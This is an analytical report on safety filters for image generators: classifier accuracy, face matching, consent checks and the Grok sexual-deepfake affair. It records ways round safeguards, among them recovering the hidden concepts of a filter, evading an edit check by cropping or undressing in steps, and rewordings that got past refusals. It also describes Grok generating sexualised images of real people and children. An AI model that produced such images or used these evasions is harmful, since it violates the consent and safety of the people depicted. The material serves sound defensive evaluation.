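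On toxic prompts in 14 languages, T3's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Ganguly and colleagues do not report results for harmless prompts in each language. If T3 treated all Japanese text as unusual, it would score well on toxic Japanese prompts but also block every harmless one.

HyPE's results suggest that this is a danger. Maljkovic and colleagues translated the harmful and harmless ViSU prompts into three languages. Recall remained between 84% and 90%, but the implied false-positive rate rose from 2% in English to 33% in Spanish, 29% in French and 24% in Italian. A service with users in many countries would need harmless training and test examples in every language it supports. Unusual spelling needs a similar check, which could use random typing errors like those Kim and colleagues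 used as a control in their dialect study.

Ganguly and colleagues propose using T3 to flag unusual prompts and a slower model to reason about the intent of those near the boundary. An image service could also send every unusual prompt to a language model with a written policy, so that a request for a medieval loom would take some extra computation instead of being refused. Ordinary-looking requests for actors and cartoon characters would still need a separate check.

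## Checking the finished image for sexual content

Output filters for sexual content work in four main ways. Some compare the finished image with stored concepts, some search it for exposed body parts, some score it for each kind of harm, and some use a vision-language model to check it against a written policy.

### Stable Diffusion's original safety checker

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 resembles the concept banks used on prompts, except that it starts from the finished picture. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, and the program compares this with 17 stored text embeddings. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the rule from the published code:

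$$\text{block } x \quad\text{if}\quad \cos(h_x, h_i) > t_i - \delta \quad\text{for any } i = 1, \dots, 17$$

Here $h_x$ is the embedding of the picture, $h_i$ is the embedding of concept $i$, and $t_i$ is the threshold for that concept. $\delta$ is zero for most pictures, but it becomes positive if the picture lies close to one of three further "special care" concepts, which makes the filter block more readily.

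The developers released the embeddings without the words behind them, to avoid exposing users to explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by encoding candidate terms until they found matching embeddings. All 17 concepts referred to nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts described children. The filter therefore did not check for violence, gore or realistic pictures of real people.

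The filter also produced false alarms. It blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had placed pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts, which would have been hard to predict from the list.

A single embedding summarises the whole picture, so a small explicit area in a busy scene may barely affect it. Rando and colleagues suggested splitting the picture into parts and checking each one.

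### Detectors of exposed body parts

NudeNet, an open object detector common in research, draws a box around each body part it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The operator chooses which labels to act on and the minimum confidence score.

*SHIFT* (2026), a study of how to steer generators away from unwanted content, counts a test picture as inappropriate if a nudity detector finds any of nine exposed body parts, using a confidence threshold of 0.6, or if a second classifier flags the picture. The nine include feet, armpits and bellies as well as breasts, genitals and buttocks, so a picture of a barefoot child building a sandcastle would fail the same test as an explicit nude. A company that copied these settings would refuse many holiday pictures. Published nudity rates are comparable only if the studies counted the same labels.

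Detectors also make mistakes on easy cases. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual check of a nudity detector on pictures chosen for obvious nudity. Overall accuracy was between 68% and 73%, and on simple generated pictures the detector missed 12% of the exposed body parts. In some of the other errors, the detector mistook one body part for another, which makes little difference if the filter blocks both.

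A company that uses a detector to adjust its generator needs a different detector to test the result. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that using the nudity detector NudeNet for both purposes can bias the safety figures, because the generator may have shifted towards producing nudity that NudeNet does not recognise.

### Classifiers with a score for each harm

A classifier scores the image as a whole. Falconsai's open model, trained on about 80,000 images, has two classes, normal and unsafe. A model from the stock-image company Freepik has four levels (neutral, low, medium and high), so an operator can choose the level at which to block images.

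Commercial services check for several kinds of harm at once. OpenAI's free moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives the example of a frame from a war film, which scored 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and almost zero for sexual content. The guide defines sexual content as material "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness.

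Only six of the 13 categories work on pictures. The category for sexual content involving minors is not one of them, and it returns a score of 0 for any picture sent without text. That score does not show that the picture is free of such content, so operators need a separate check for it.

OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that thresholds may need adjusting as it updates the model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy figures only for text, so judging the service's accuracy on images requires outside tests.

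Amazon's equivalent, Rekognition, arranges its labels in a hierarchy, so a business can block nudity while allowing merely suggestive pictures. By default, it returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50%, according to the *ModerationLabel* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS advertises in *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* that the service flags "up to 95% of unsafe content".

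### A vision-language model with a written policy

Google's ShieldGemma 2, an open model with 4 billion parameters, takes a picture and one written rule as input and outputs whether the picture breaks the rule. The standard sexual-content rule forbids "explicit or graphic sexual acts", with examples including pornography and erotic nudity. Operators can replace this wording.

The answer comes as a probability. If $L_Y$ and $L_N$ are the log-likelihoods that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", the score in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is

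$$\frac{e^{L_Y/T} + \alpha}{e^{L_Y/T} + e^{L_N/T} + 2\alpha}$$

The constants $T$ and $\alpha$ control how extreme the scores can be. Suppose "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.6 and "No" has a likelihood of 0.3. With $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the score is 0.67. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 moves the score closer to 0.5, to 0.64.

Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on generated pictures and on photographs from the web, with labels from its larger Gemini model. On Google's test of about 500 generated pictures, 39% of which were sexual, ShieldGemma 2 had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 89.7%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sexual pictures. GPT-4o mini, a general model from OpenAI, had a higher recall with the same policy (97.7%) but a precision of only 68.3%. The test pictures came from the same Google pipeline that produced some of the training pictures, so they probably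 suited ShieldGemma 2 better than pictures from other sources would.

Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page lists no later version, but other groups have continued the approach. For *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that can apply a new category once the operator describes it in the prompt. Their hand-labelled test set contains 2,863 pictures, 2,213 of them generated, and has separate categories for sex organs, adult cartoons and merely "sexy" pictures. SafeVision's accuracy over all 15 categories was 91.3%, 15.5 percentage points above GPT-4o's.

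General models also sometimes refuse to assess a picture. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, GPT-4o declined to score some unsafe pictures, and the researchers counted every refusal as unsafe. A filter needs the same rule, because a program that treats a missing answer as a "No" may release some of the most explicit pictures.

### Photographs and generated pictures

Many of these filters were trained on photographs, which differ from generated pictures in style and composition. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 10,146 pictures, some from the web and some from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. The table shows its F1 scores on sexual content. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $r$ as $2Pr/(P+r)$ and is 1 for a perfect filter.

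| Filter | Trained on | Web pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | web pictures | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | web pictures | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | generated pictures | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V (general model) | | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| LLaVA (general model) | | 0.674 | 0.866 |

The two filters trained on web pictures did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did better on them. But F1 also depends on the proportion of unsafe pictures, so part of each difference could come from the two collections having different proportions.

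A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Qu and colleagues noticed that the filters often missed nudity in an artistic style and pictures arranged in a grid, as image generators often present them. They took 17 sexual or violent photographs that the filters had classified correctly and made nine versions of each, six in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and three as grids of different sizes. The filters generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grids larger.

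Whether a filter has failed when it misses a nude oil painting depends on the policy. Qu and colleagues counted artistic nudity as unsafe, but the European ban on intimate deepfakes covers only realistic pictures. A company that mainly wants to stop fake nudes of real people should therefore test its filter on photorealistic images, where style may cause fewer misses.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes a later filter, Freepik's classifier, as more accurate than other public ones, especially on generated pictures. But filters still miss some unsafe pictures from newer generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* removed every picture that an NSFW detector flagged and scored the rest with a separate moderation service. Among the remaining pictures, those from generators built on multimodal language models still had higher unsafe scores than those from diffusion models.

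### Three moderation systems on 1,500 generated pictures

Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiment with rewritten news captions gives the most direct comparison of current services. It used five open-weight generators with their external filters switched off: SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and two hobbyist-retrained models, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL. The researchers took about 50 images per generator made from ordinary captions and 50 from each of five kinds of harmful rewrite: sexual, gory, stereotyping, hateful and promoting self-harm.

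Eight people labelled these 1,500 pictures, and each picture received at least four ratings. They rated each harm as absent, mild, moderate or extreme. Their agreement on sexual content was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. "Mild" included suggestive poses or clothing without nudity or a sexual act, and the main analysis counted these pictures as sexual.

The researchers then ran ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition on the same pictures, with a threshold of 0.5 for each. The approximate counts in the table are based on about 184 sexual pictures and 1,316 others, totals worked out from the published percentages.

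| System | Sexual pictures flagged | Other pictures flagged | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 56 of 184 | 1 of 1,316 | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| Rekognition | 130 of 184 | 71 of 1,316 | 64.7% | 70.7% | 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma | 37 of 184 | 333 of 1,316 | 10.0% | 20.1% | 0.50 |

OpenAI's service missed seven in ten sexual pictures, yet its AUROC was 0.92. Many of the missed pictures must therefore have scored below 0.5 but above most of the harmless ones. A threshold of 0.1, for example, would catch a sexual picture that scored 0.2, and few harmless pictures may score that high. The service raised only one false alarm in 1,316, so an operator has plenty of room to lower the threshold. How far to lower it depends on the operator's own traffic, where sexual pictures are probably much rarer than the 12% in this sample, which would reduce precision.

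ShieldGemma's AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, which indicates that changing the threshold would not help. A lower threshold would block more sexual pictures, but also more harmless ones at about the same rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 25% of the harmless pictures and only 20% of the sexual ones.

Rekognition looks better than OpenAI's service on recall and worse on precision, but the two were operating at very different levels of strictness. Rekognition blocked 5.4% of harmless pictures and OpenAI's service less than 0.1%. The AUROC favours OpenAI, though that comparison may be unfair to Rekognition. If a filter provides only a yes or no, its AUROC is

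$$\frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.707 - 0.054}{2} \approx 0.83$$

which is exactly the published figure. Rekognition hides labels below 50% confidence by default, so the researchers probably had no scores with which to rank the pictures it did not flag. An operator who lowered that limit might catch more of them. As tested, the service fell well short of the advertised 95%.

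### How explicitness and the generator change the result

Some of the misses depend on whether mild pictures count as sexual. Giakoumoglou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the mild pictures counted as safe, which left about 124 sexual pictures. OpenAI's recall rose to 44.4% and Rekognition's to 81.5%, while ShieldGemma's AUROC was 0.51. Comparing the two sets of results shows that OpenAI's service flagged only about one of the 60 mild pictures, and Rekognition about half. A company that allows suggestive pictures would regard most of OpenAI's decisions on the mild pictures as correct, but the service still missed more than half of the clearly sexual ones.

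The generator seems to matter even more. The next table covers pictures made from sexual prompts. It compares human labels for a sample of them with the share of the full set that OpenAI's service flagged.

| Generator | Sexual according to people | Flagged by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% |
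| SDXL | 32% | 10.6% |

People found the most sexual content in FLUX.1-dev's pictures, but the service flagged few of them. The service's recall could be above 80% for AbsoluteReality and below 20% for FLUX.1-dev. These estimates are rough because people labelled only 50 pictures from each generator, and the hobbyist models may produce more explicit nudity, which is easier to detect. Still, an average over five generators could badly mislead a company that runs only one. FLUX.1-dev's harmful pictures also looked the most real. Across all five harms, annotators rated 31% of them as indistinguishable from photographs, compared with 1.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

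The systems' performance varied by type of harm. On violence, OpenAI's service and Rekognition both had a precision above 93%, with recalls of 69% and 63% respectively. On self-harm, OpenAI's service again had a high AUROC (0.95) but a low recall (15%), probably because its threshold was too high. All three systems did no better than chance at detecting stereotypes. OpenAI's service also failed on hateful pictures, as expected, since its hate categories accept only text.

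### What went wrong with ShieldGemma

Giakoumoglou and colleagues write only "ShieldGemma", which is also the name of the first version, a text filter, but they cite the report on ShieldGemma 2, so they tested the image model. Google recommends ShieldGemma 2 for checking the output of image generators, among other uses.

It is less clear whether the study ran the model as Google intended. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* calls for a fixed instruction containing one policy, followed by a comparison of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The study does not give its policy text or explain how it obtained the scores. These details could matter a great deal because Google warns that the model is "highly sensitive" to the wording of the policy.

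Google's narrow definition of sexual content cannot explain the result by itself. It might lead the model to pass suggestive pictures, but the AUROC barely changed when those pictures counted as safe. The same model ranked violent pictures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. A mistake in the sexual-content set-up is a plausible explanation, though the study does not prove it.

ShieldGemma 2 also did badly in a second outside test, but in a different way. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) compared their company's child-safety filter with several others on the 1,054 pictures in UnsafeBench's sexual category, of which 683 were unsafe. ShieldGemma 2's accuracy was 64.8%, the same as a filter would get by flagging every picture. The rates below are calculated from the paper's published accuracy, precision and F1.

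| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 41% | 7% | 7 ms |
| Freepik | 76% | 21% | 16 ms |
| KidsNanny, picture classifier only | 89% | 36% | 12 ms |
| LlavaGuard (7 billion parameters) | 83% | 25% | 4,138 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 89% | 80% | 1,136 ms |

Here ShieldGemma 2 caught most of the unsafe pictures but also flagged 80% of the safe ones, compared with 25% in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study. The large gap suggests that the two teams used different policies, scoring methods or both, although their pictures also differed. The paper *ShieldGemma 2* also reports a weak result on UnsafeBench. After Google relabelled the pictures to fit its narrower policy, the model's F1 on sexual content was 0.64, higher than the scores of the three other models tested but far below its 0.89 on Google's own pictures.

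Panchal and colleagues had a commercial interest in the results, and all the false-positive rates are high partly because UnsafeBench's safe pictures came from searches for unsafe material. Even so, size and computing time were poor guides to quality. Freepik's small classifier performed nearly as well as LlavaGuard in less than a hundredth of the computing time. An operator considering ShieldGemma 2 should run it with the recommended instruction on a few hundred labelled pictures from its own generator, and check the AUROC before choosing a threshold.

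A picture's sexual content can also be in its text, as in a meme or a screenshot. Panchal and colleagues found 44 such pictures in the set, 25 of them unsafe. LlavaGuard caught 14 of the 25. ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 but also flagged 14 safe pictures. KidsNanny, which extracts the text and passes it to a language model, caught all 25 and flagged eight safe pictures. The sample is small, but checking extracted text makes sense for generators that can write legibly.

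### Whether the person exists and agreed

All of these filters give a fake nude of a real classmate the same score as a picture of an invented woman if the two look alike. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-undressed pictures on the forum 4chan, shows how many separate questions a single case can involve. It used Falconsai's classifier to find nudity, a commercial detector to find AI-generated content, a third model to recognise undressing edits, and a system built on Google's Gemini to recognise celebrities.

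The undressing detector was trained on only 164 pictures, half originals and half edited versions. It made no mistakes on 42 others, but that is too few to show how well it would work on other images. The celebrity classifier cannot help a private person whose face the model does not recognize. Matching faces against reference photographs can identify some of these people, but only if the operator has their pictures.

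None of the four tools tests for consent, and even a better image classifier could not. A company that allows adult content can use a high score for sexual content only to identify which pictures need a check of the person's identity and recorded consent.

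## Protecting real people, including in edited photographs

Before an operator can check identity and consent, it has to decide which pictures of real people to allow.

### Four rules on likeness

Operators mostly use some combination of four rules.

| Rule | What the system must detect | Harmless requests it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No named people | Any personal name in the prompt | A portrait of Napoleon, a birthday card for "my friend Anna" | Descriptions without a name, uploaded photographs |
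| No public figures | A name or face on a list | Satire, illustrations for news stories | Everyone who is not on the list |
| No sexual content with a real face | Sexual content, and a face that belongs to a real person | Pictures that an adult has agreed to | Deceptive pictures without sexual content |
| Likeness only with enrolled consent | Any real face, and a match with the record of someone who agreed | Family photographs of people who never enrolled | A stranger whose face resembles an enrolled person's |

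A system can enforce the ban on sexual content with a real face without knowing whose face it is, but to enforce the consent rule it must know who the person is and whether they have agreed. OpenAI applied the consent rule in the video app Sora, launched in September 2025, where users recorded a short video of themselves and chose who else could use their likeness. The live recording matters because a service that accepted a still photograph would let anyone enrol a stranger.

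### The policies of OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid non-consensual intimate content and the use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could pass for authentic. They don't ban all pictures of real people. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let anyone who objected opt out. The system has to recognise a person to honour their opt-out, so OpenAI still needs a list of names or faces.

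Google's December 2024 policy bans non-consensual intimate imagery, content made for pornography, and undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive. The ban on pornography also covers invented people, so Google's filters can often block a sexual picture without determining whether the person in it is real.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, allows more sexual content, so its filters have to distinguish real people from imaginary ones. When the Grok affair began, xAI's acceptable-use policy forbade pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. In a post from 14 January 2026, reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Real and imaginary people can look identical in a picture,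 so a system can apply this rule only if it also has information about where the picture came from.

None of these policies settles what counts as undressing someone. In October 2026 the *Guardian* gave several chatbots an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove it. According to *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab but declined to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that removing the dress would expose the body. For a woman who wears a hijab in public, a picture of her uncovered hair can also be a serious violation, but a nudity classifier would score it near zero.

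### Matching names

To find public figures' names in a prompt, the program standardises spelling and capital letters, then looks up each word or phrase in the list of names. A ban on all named people needs a named-entity recogniser, a model that marks which words in a sentence are names. It has to classify "Washington" in "Washington in the snow" as a city, a state or a president.

People also share names, so a request for a cartoon of "my colleague Chris Evans" will trigger a filter that protects the actor. The same filter will miss a request for "the current French president" because the phrase contains no name. A language model can identify people from such descriptions, but only if it has information about them.

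A private person's name is usually harmless by itself, because the generator has never learned that person's face. The danger to private people comes mainly from uploaded photographs, which a user can edit without naming anyone.

### Matching faces against a gallery

A face matcher finds the face in a picture, straightens it, and converts it into an embedding. Its training places two photographs of the same person close together, even when the light or hairstyle differs. The gallery is a stored set of such embeddings, one or more for each protected person. With $h_x$ for the new face, $g_i$ for enrolled face $i$ and $\gamma$ for the threshold, the rule is

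$$\text{match if}\quad \max_{i}\ \cos(h_x,\, g_i) > \gamma$$

A concept bank for prompts works the same way and has the same weakness, since each extra entry is another chance of a false match. If one comparison falsely matches with probability $f$ and the gallery holds $N$ people, the probability that an unrelated face matches at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^N \approx 1 - e^{-fN}$$

With a false-match chance of one in a million and 100,000 enrolled faces, $fN$ is 0.1 and $P$ is about 9.5%. The table gives the result for other galleries.

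| People in the gallery | False-match chance of 1 in a million | False-match chance of 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |

Suppose a service receives a million pictures with one face each, and 5,000 of them show someone in the gallery of 100,000. A matcher that recognises 95% of those people finds 4,750. It also raises about 94,700 false matches among the other pictures, so only about one match in 21 is correct. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the matcher then misses more enrolled people, especially those shown in profile, in poor light or in a painted style.

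The formula wrongly assumes that errors are independent. Relatives and lookalikes match each other far more often than random strangers do. The US standards agency NIST found in 2019 that false matches in one-to-one comparisons were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. An average of one in a million can therefore hide a much higher rate of wrongful refusals for some users.

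An operator can avoid most false matches by making fewer comparisons. If a prompt names an actress, the system can compare the finished picture with photographs of her alone, and the chance of a false match stays at one in a million. The consent rule also requires few comparisons, because the system only has to compare an uploaded face with the records of the user and of the people who gave that user permission. But a false match under this rule lets the user edit a stranger's photograph, whereas a false match in a gallery of protected people blocks a harmless request.

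### The privacy cost of a gallery

To search a gallery, the company has to convert every face in every upload into an embedding, including the faces of bystanders and people who have never used the service. Anyone with access to the system could then use it to identify strangers from a snapshot. If someone steals the gallery, the people in it can't change their faces as they would a password.

European regulators already treat this kind of processing as sensitive. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European authorities examined Grok's pictures as potentially unlawful processing of personal and biometric data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. For deepfakes, the Italian authority requires both a general legal basis and one of the special conditions in Article 9(2), such as explicit consent. A company that collected the faces of 100,000 people to protect them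 would probably have to meet the same requirements. A gallery of people who enrolled themselves is easier to justify but leaves out nearly everyone.

Private individuals are not in such a gallery unless they enrol, and most victims would have no reason to enrol before someone targets them. Enrolling whole populations would not help either, because at one false match per million comparisons, a gallery of only a million people would wrongly match most faces of people who are not in it.

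### Checking an uploaded photograph

When a user uploads a photograph to edit, it already contains a reference picture of the face, so the company can protect a private person without a gallery. A face detector first checks whether anyone is in the photograph. The system then has to decide whether that person is real.

A detector of synthetic images could try to exempt invented people, but whenever it mistook a real photograph for a synthetic one, a real person would be unprotected. It is safer to treat every realistic face as real, although this blocks some harmless edits, such as a new outfit for an invented fashion model. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Gemini initially took this approach in the *Guardian* test, refusing because it could not alter real people's appearance without their consent, although the woman was AI-generated.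 When the newspaper asked it to make her look more "western", it produced a picture of her without the hijab.

A check that depends on the wording of the instruction can fail in this way. An operator can also compare the photograph before and after the edit. Let $h_u$ and $h_o$ be the face embeddings of the upload and the output, and $s_u$ and $s_o$ their scores from a classifier of exposed skin. The system could

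$$\text{block if}\quad \cos(h_u,\, h_o) > \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad s_o - s_u > \delta$$

The first condition tests whether the face is still the same person's, and the second tests whether the edit has removed clothing. In an invented example with $\delta = 0.3$, the check would allow a change of sky that moves a beach snapshot's score from 0.50 to 0.52, but block a request for a bikini that raises an office portrait's score from 0.05 to 0.55. An ordinary output filter that blocks only scores above 0.7 would allow both edits.

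Users can evade this check by cropping out the face and pasting it back later, or by removing clothing in small steps and uploading each result as a new photograph. The check also wrongly blocks people who want to try on swimwear in a picture of themselves, unless the system has a record of their consent. It would also have allowed the hijab edit, unless the operator had trained the classifier to count religious head coverings.

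### The Grok affair

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, its chatbot's image tool, in July 2025, according to Mondaq. That summer it also released a "spicy" mode for pornographic content. In December 2025 it let users edit existing photographs and built this function into X, the social network Musk also owns. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, describes how a user could reply to another person's post, tag Grok's account and ask for a change to the picture.

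The image editor did not require consent from the person who had posted a photograph or notify them of the edit, as Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*. A stand-alone generator usually has no record of who owns an uploaded photograph, but X had a record of which account had posted the picture and which account was trying to alter it. It could have refused edits by anyone other than the poster, or let each user decide whether others could edit their pictures. A coalition of 35 attorneys general later demanded such a control, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*.

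Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis and place them in sexual poses. Three groups counted the results. Bouchaud's AI Forensics report, *Grok Unleashed*, examined 20,000 pictures that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 53% contained people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures that Grok generated between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts. The analysis found 12,995 sexualised pictures in the sample, or 65%, and 101 of these probably showed children. Scaled up to all the pictures, the counts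 gave

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62\text{ million} \approx 3.0\text{ million}, \qquad \frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62\text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

Random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 30,000 pictures either way to the total, at the 95% confidence level. For the pictures of children, the range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The AI classifier's mistakes and the definition of "sexualised" could matter more. The total also doesn't measure how many pictures were made without consent, because no classifier can detect that.

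The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) supports this scale with a separate estimate that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days, or at least 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted. The CCDH's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Most of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million therefore seems to come from whom the two teams counted.

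These numbers don't show which filters were running. If the output filter looked for nudity, it would have passed many of the bikini pictures even when working correctly. Removal after publication was slow. Silverman reports that nearly 30% of the sexualised pictures of children that the CCDH identified were still publicly accessible on X a week or more later.

### The restrictions of January 2026

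Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that an admission of "lapses in safeguards" had appeared on Grok's account by 3 January. The chatbot generated that text, so the admission is weak evidence of what the company's engineers had found.

On 9 January X limited image editing to paying users, but it added no check on their requests or the resulting pictures. Futurism notes that subscribers could still use the tool to undress people in pictures, and that Grok's website continued to produce graphic pictures for free. Some non-subscribers could also still edit pictures, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

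On 14 January, X's Safety account announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The wording covered bikinis as well as nudity, but the measures applied only to that account. Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that the separate Grok app still undressed people. A company that offers one generator through a social network, an app and a website has to apply the same check to all three.

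The news agency Reuters then tested the new limits by having nine reporters give Grok photographs and requests (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026)). According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a second round five days later, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 29 of 43 prompts.

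The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance. The reporters also chose the prompts to probe for abuse, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users obtained such pictures. The test is much stronger evidence that the prompt check failed. The prompts included the fact that the person had not agreed, which a picture could never show, and Grok often generated the picture anyway. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so available technology could have prevented this failure.

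Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. His office found that the companies had improved their safeguards but that their response was insufficient. According to Mondaq, the companies did not complete a privacy assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after its launch. Dufresne recommended suspending the tool until adequate safeguards were in place, but the companies disagreed with the findings and kept it running. FIPA's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) quotes him as saying that there were fewer such deepfakes but that some were still available.

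That month *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the pages *WIRED* had identified. Pictures online in June may predate the restrictions, so the finding is stronger evidence that xAI failed to search stored pictures than that it failed to block new ones. A company that tightens its output filter can run the new version on everything it already hosts.

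### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

The city of Baltimore sued over Grok in March 2026 under its consumer-protection ordinance. Virginia and Oregon filed the first suits by US states on 23 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). The defendants include X and Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). The allegations concern several checks, and no court has yet ruled on them.

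Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filters for prompts and outputs, and outside evaluation, and that the companies did not effectively monitor how users got round restrictions. Virginia's complaint focuses on the model's instructions. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports the allegation that Grok's published system prompt, the standing text that guides its behaviour, included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean someone underage. If a language model serves as the prompt filter, such text acts like a higher threshold for blocking, because it directs the model to allow doubtful requests.

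Virginia also alleges that the January paywall only made generating these pictures profitable, and that users could still create them through the separate app and website. According to Popular AI, the state's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before it sued. A filter that works on some wordings and fails on others could explain this.

SpaceXSI answered that such material has no place on X or in Grok, and that the people who made it had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that its classifiers screen every prompt before generation and check every output afterwards. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the company had sued a user in July over sexualised pictures of adults and children.

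The company's statement and Oregon's allegation about filters could both be true. A classifier can check every picture and still miss most of the harmful ones, as the low recall of some commercial services on generated pictures showed. The statement describes the system in November 2026 and gives no error rates, while much of the complaint concerns December 2025 and January 2026. Records of the thresholds used in each period, and of what the filters scored and allowed, would help resolve the question.

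In the Reuters test, reporters stated the harm openly and still received pictures, which fits poorly with the claim that abusers had to work hard to get past the safeguards. The test came after the January restrictions, so the earlier version was probably not stricter. The company's November promise is also narrower than its January one. It is to refuse "explicit images" of minors or real people, and a bikini picture may not count as explicit.

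Oregon's complaint also cites the companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearing house. Silverman reports that these rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase is ambiguous evidence about safeguards, because more abuse and better detection both lead to more reports.

### What the law requires of generators

Most laws on intimate imagery apply to the person who publishes a picture or the platform that hosts it. The criminal provisions of the US Take It Down Act apply to people who publish such pictures, and its 48-hour removal duty, enforceable since May 2026, applies to platforms. The act doesn't require image generators to filter prompts or outputs. The removal duty applies mainly to services that carry material posted by users, so it may not cover a service that shows each picture only to the user who requested it.

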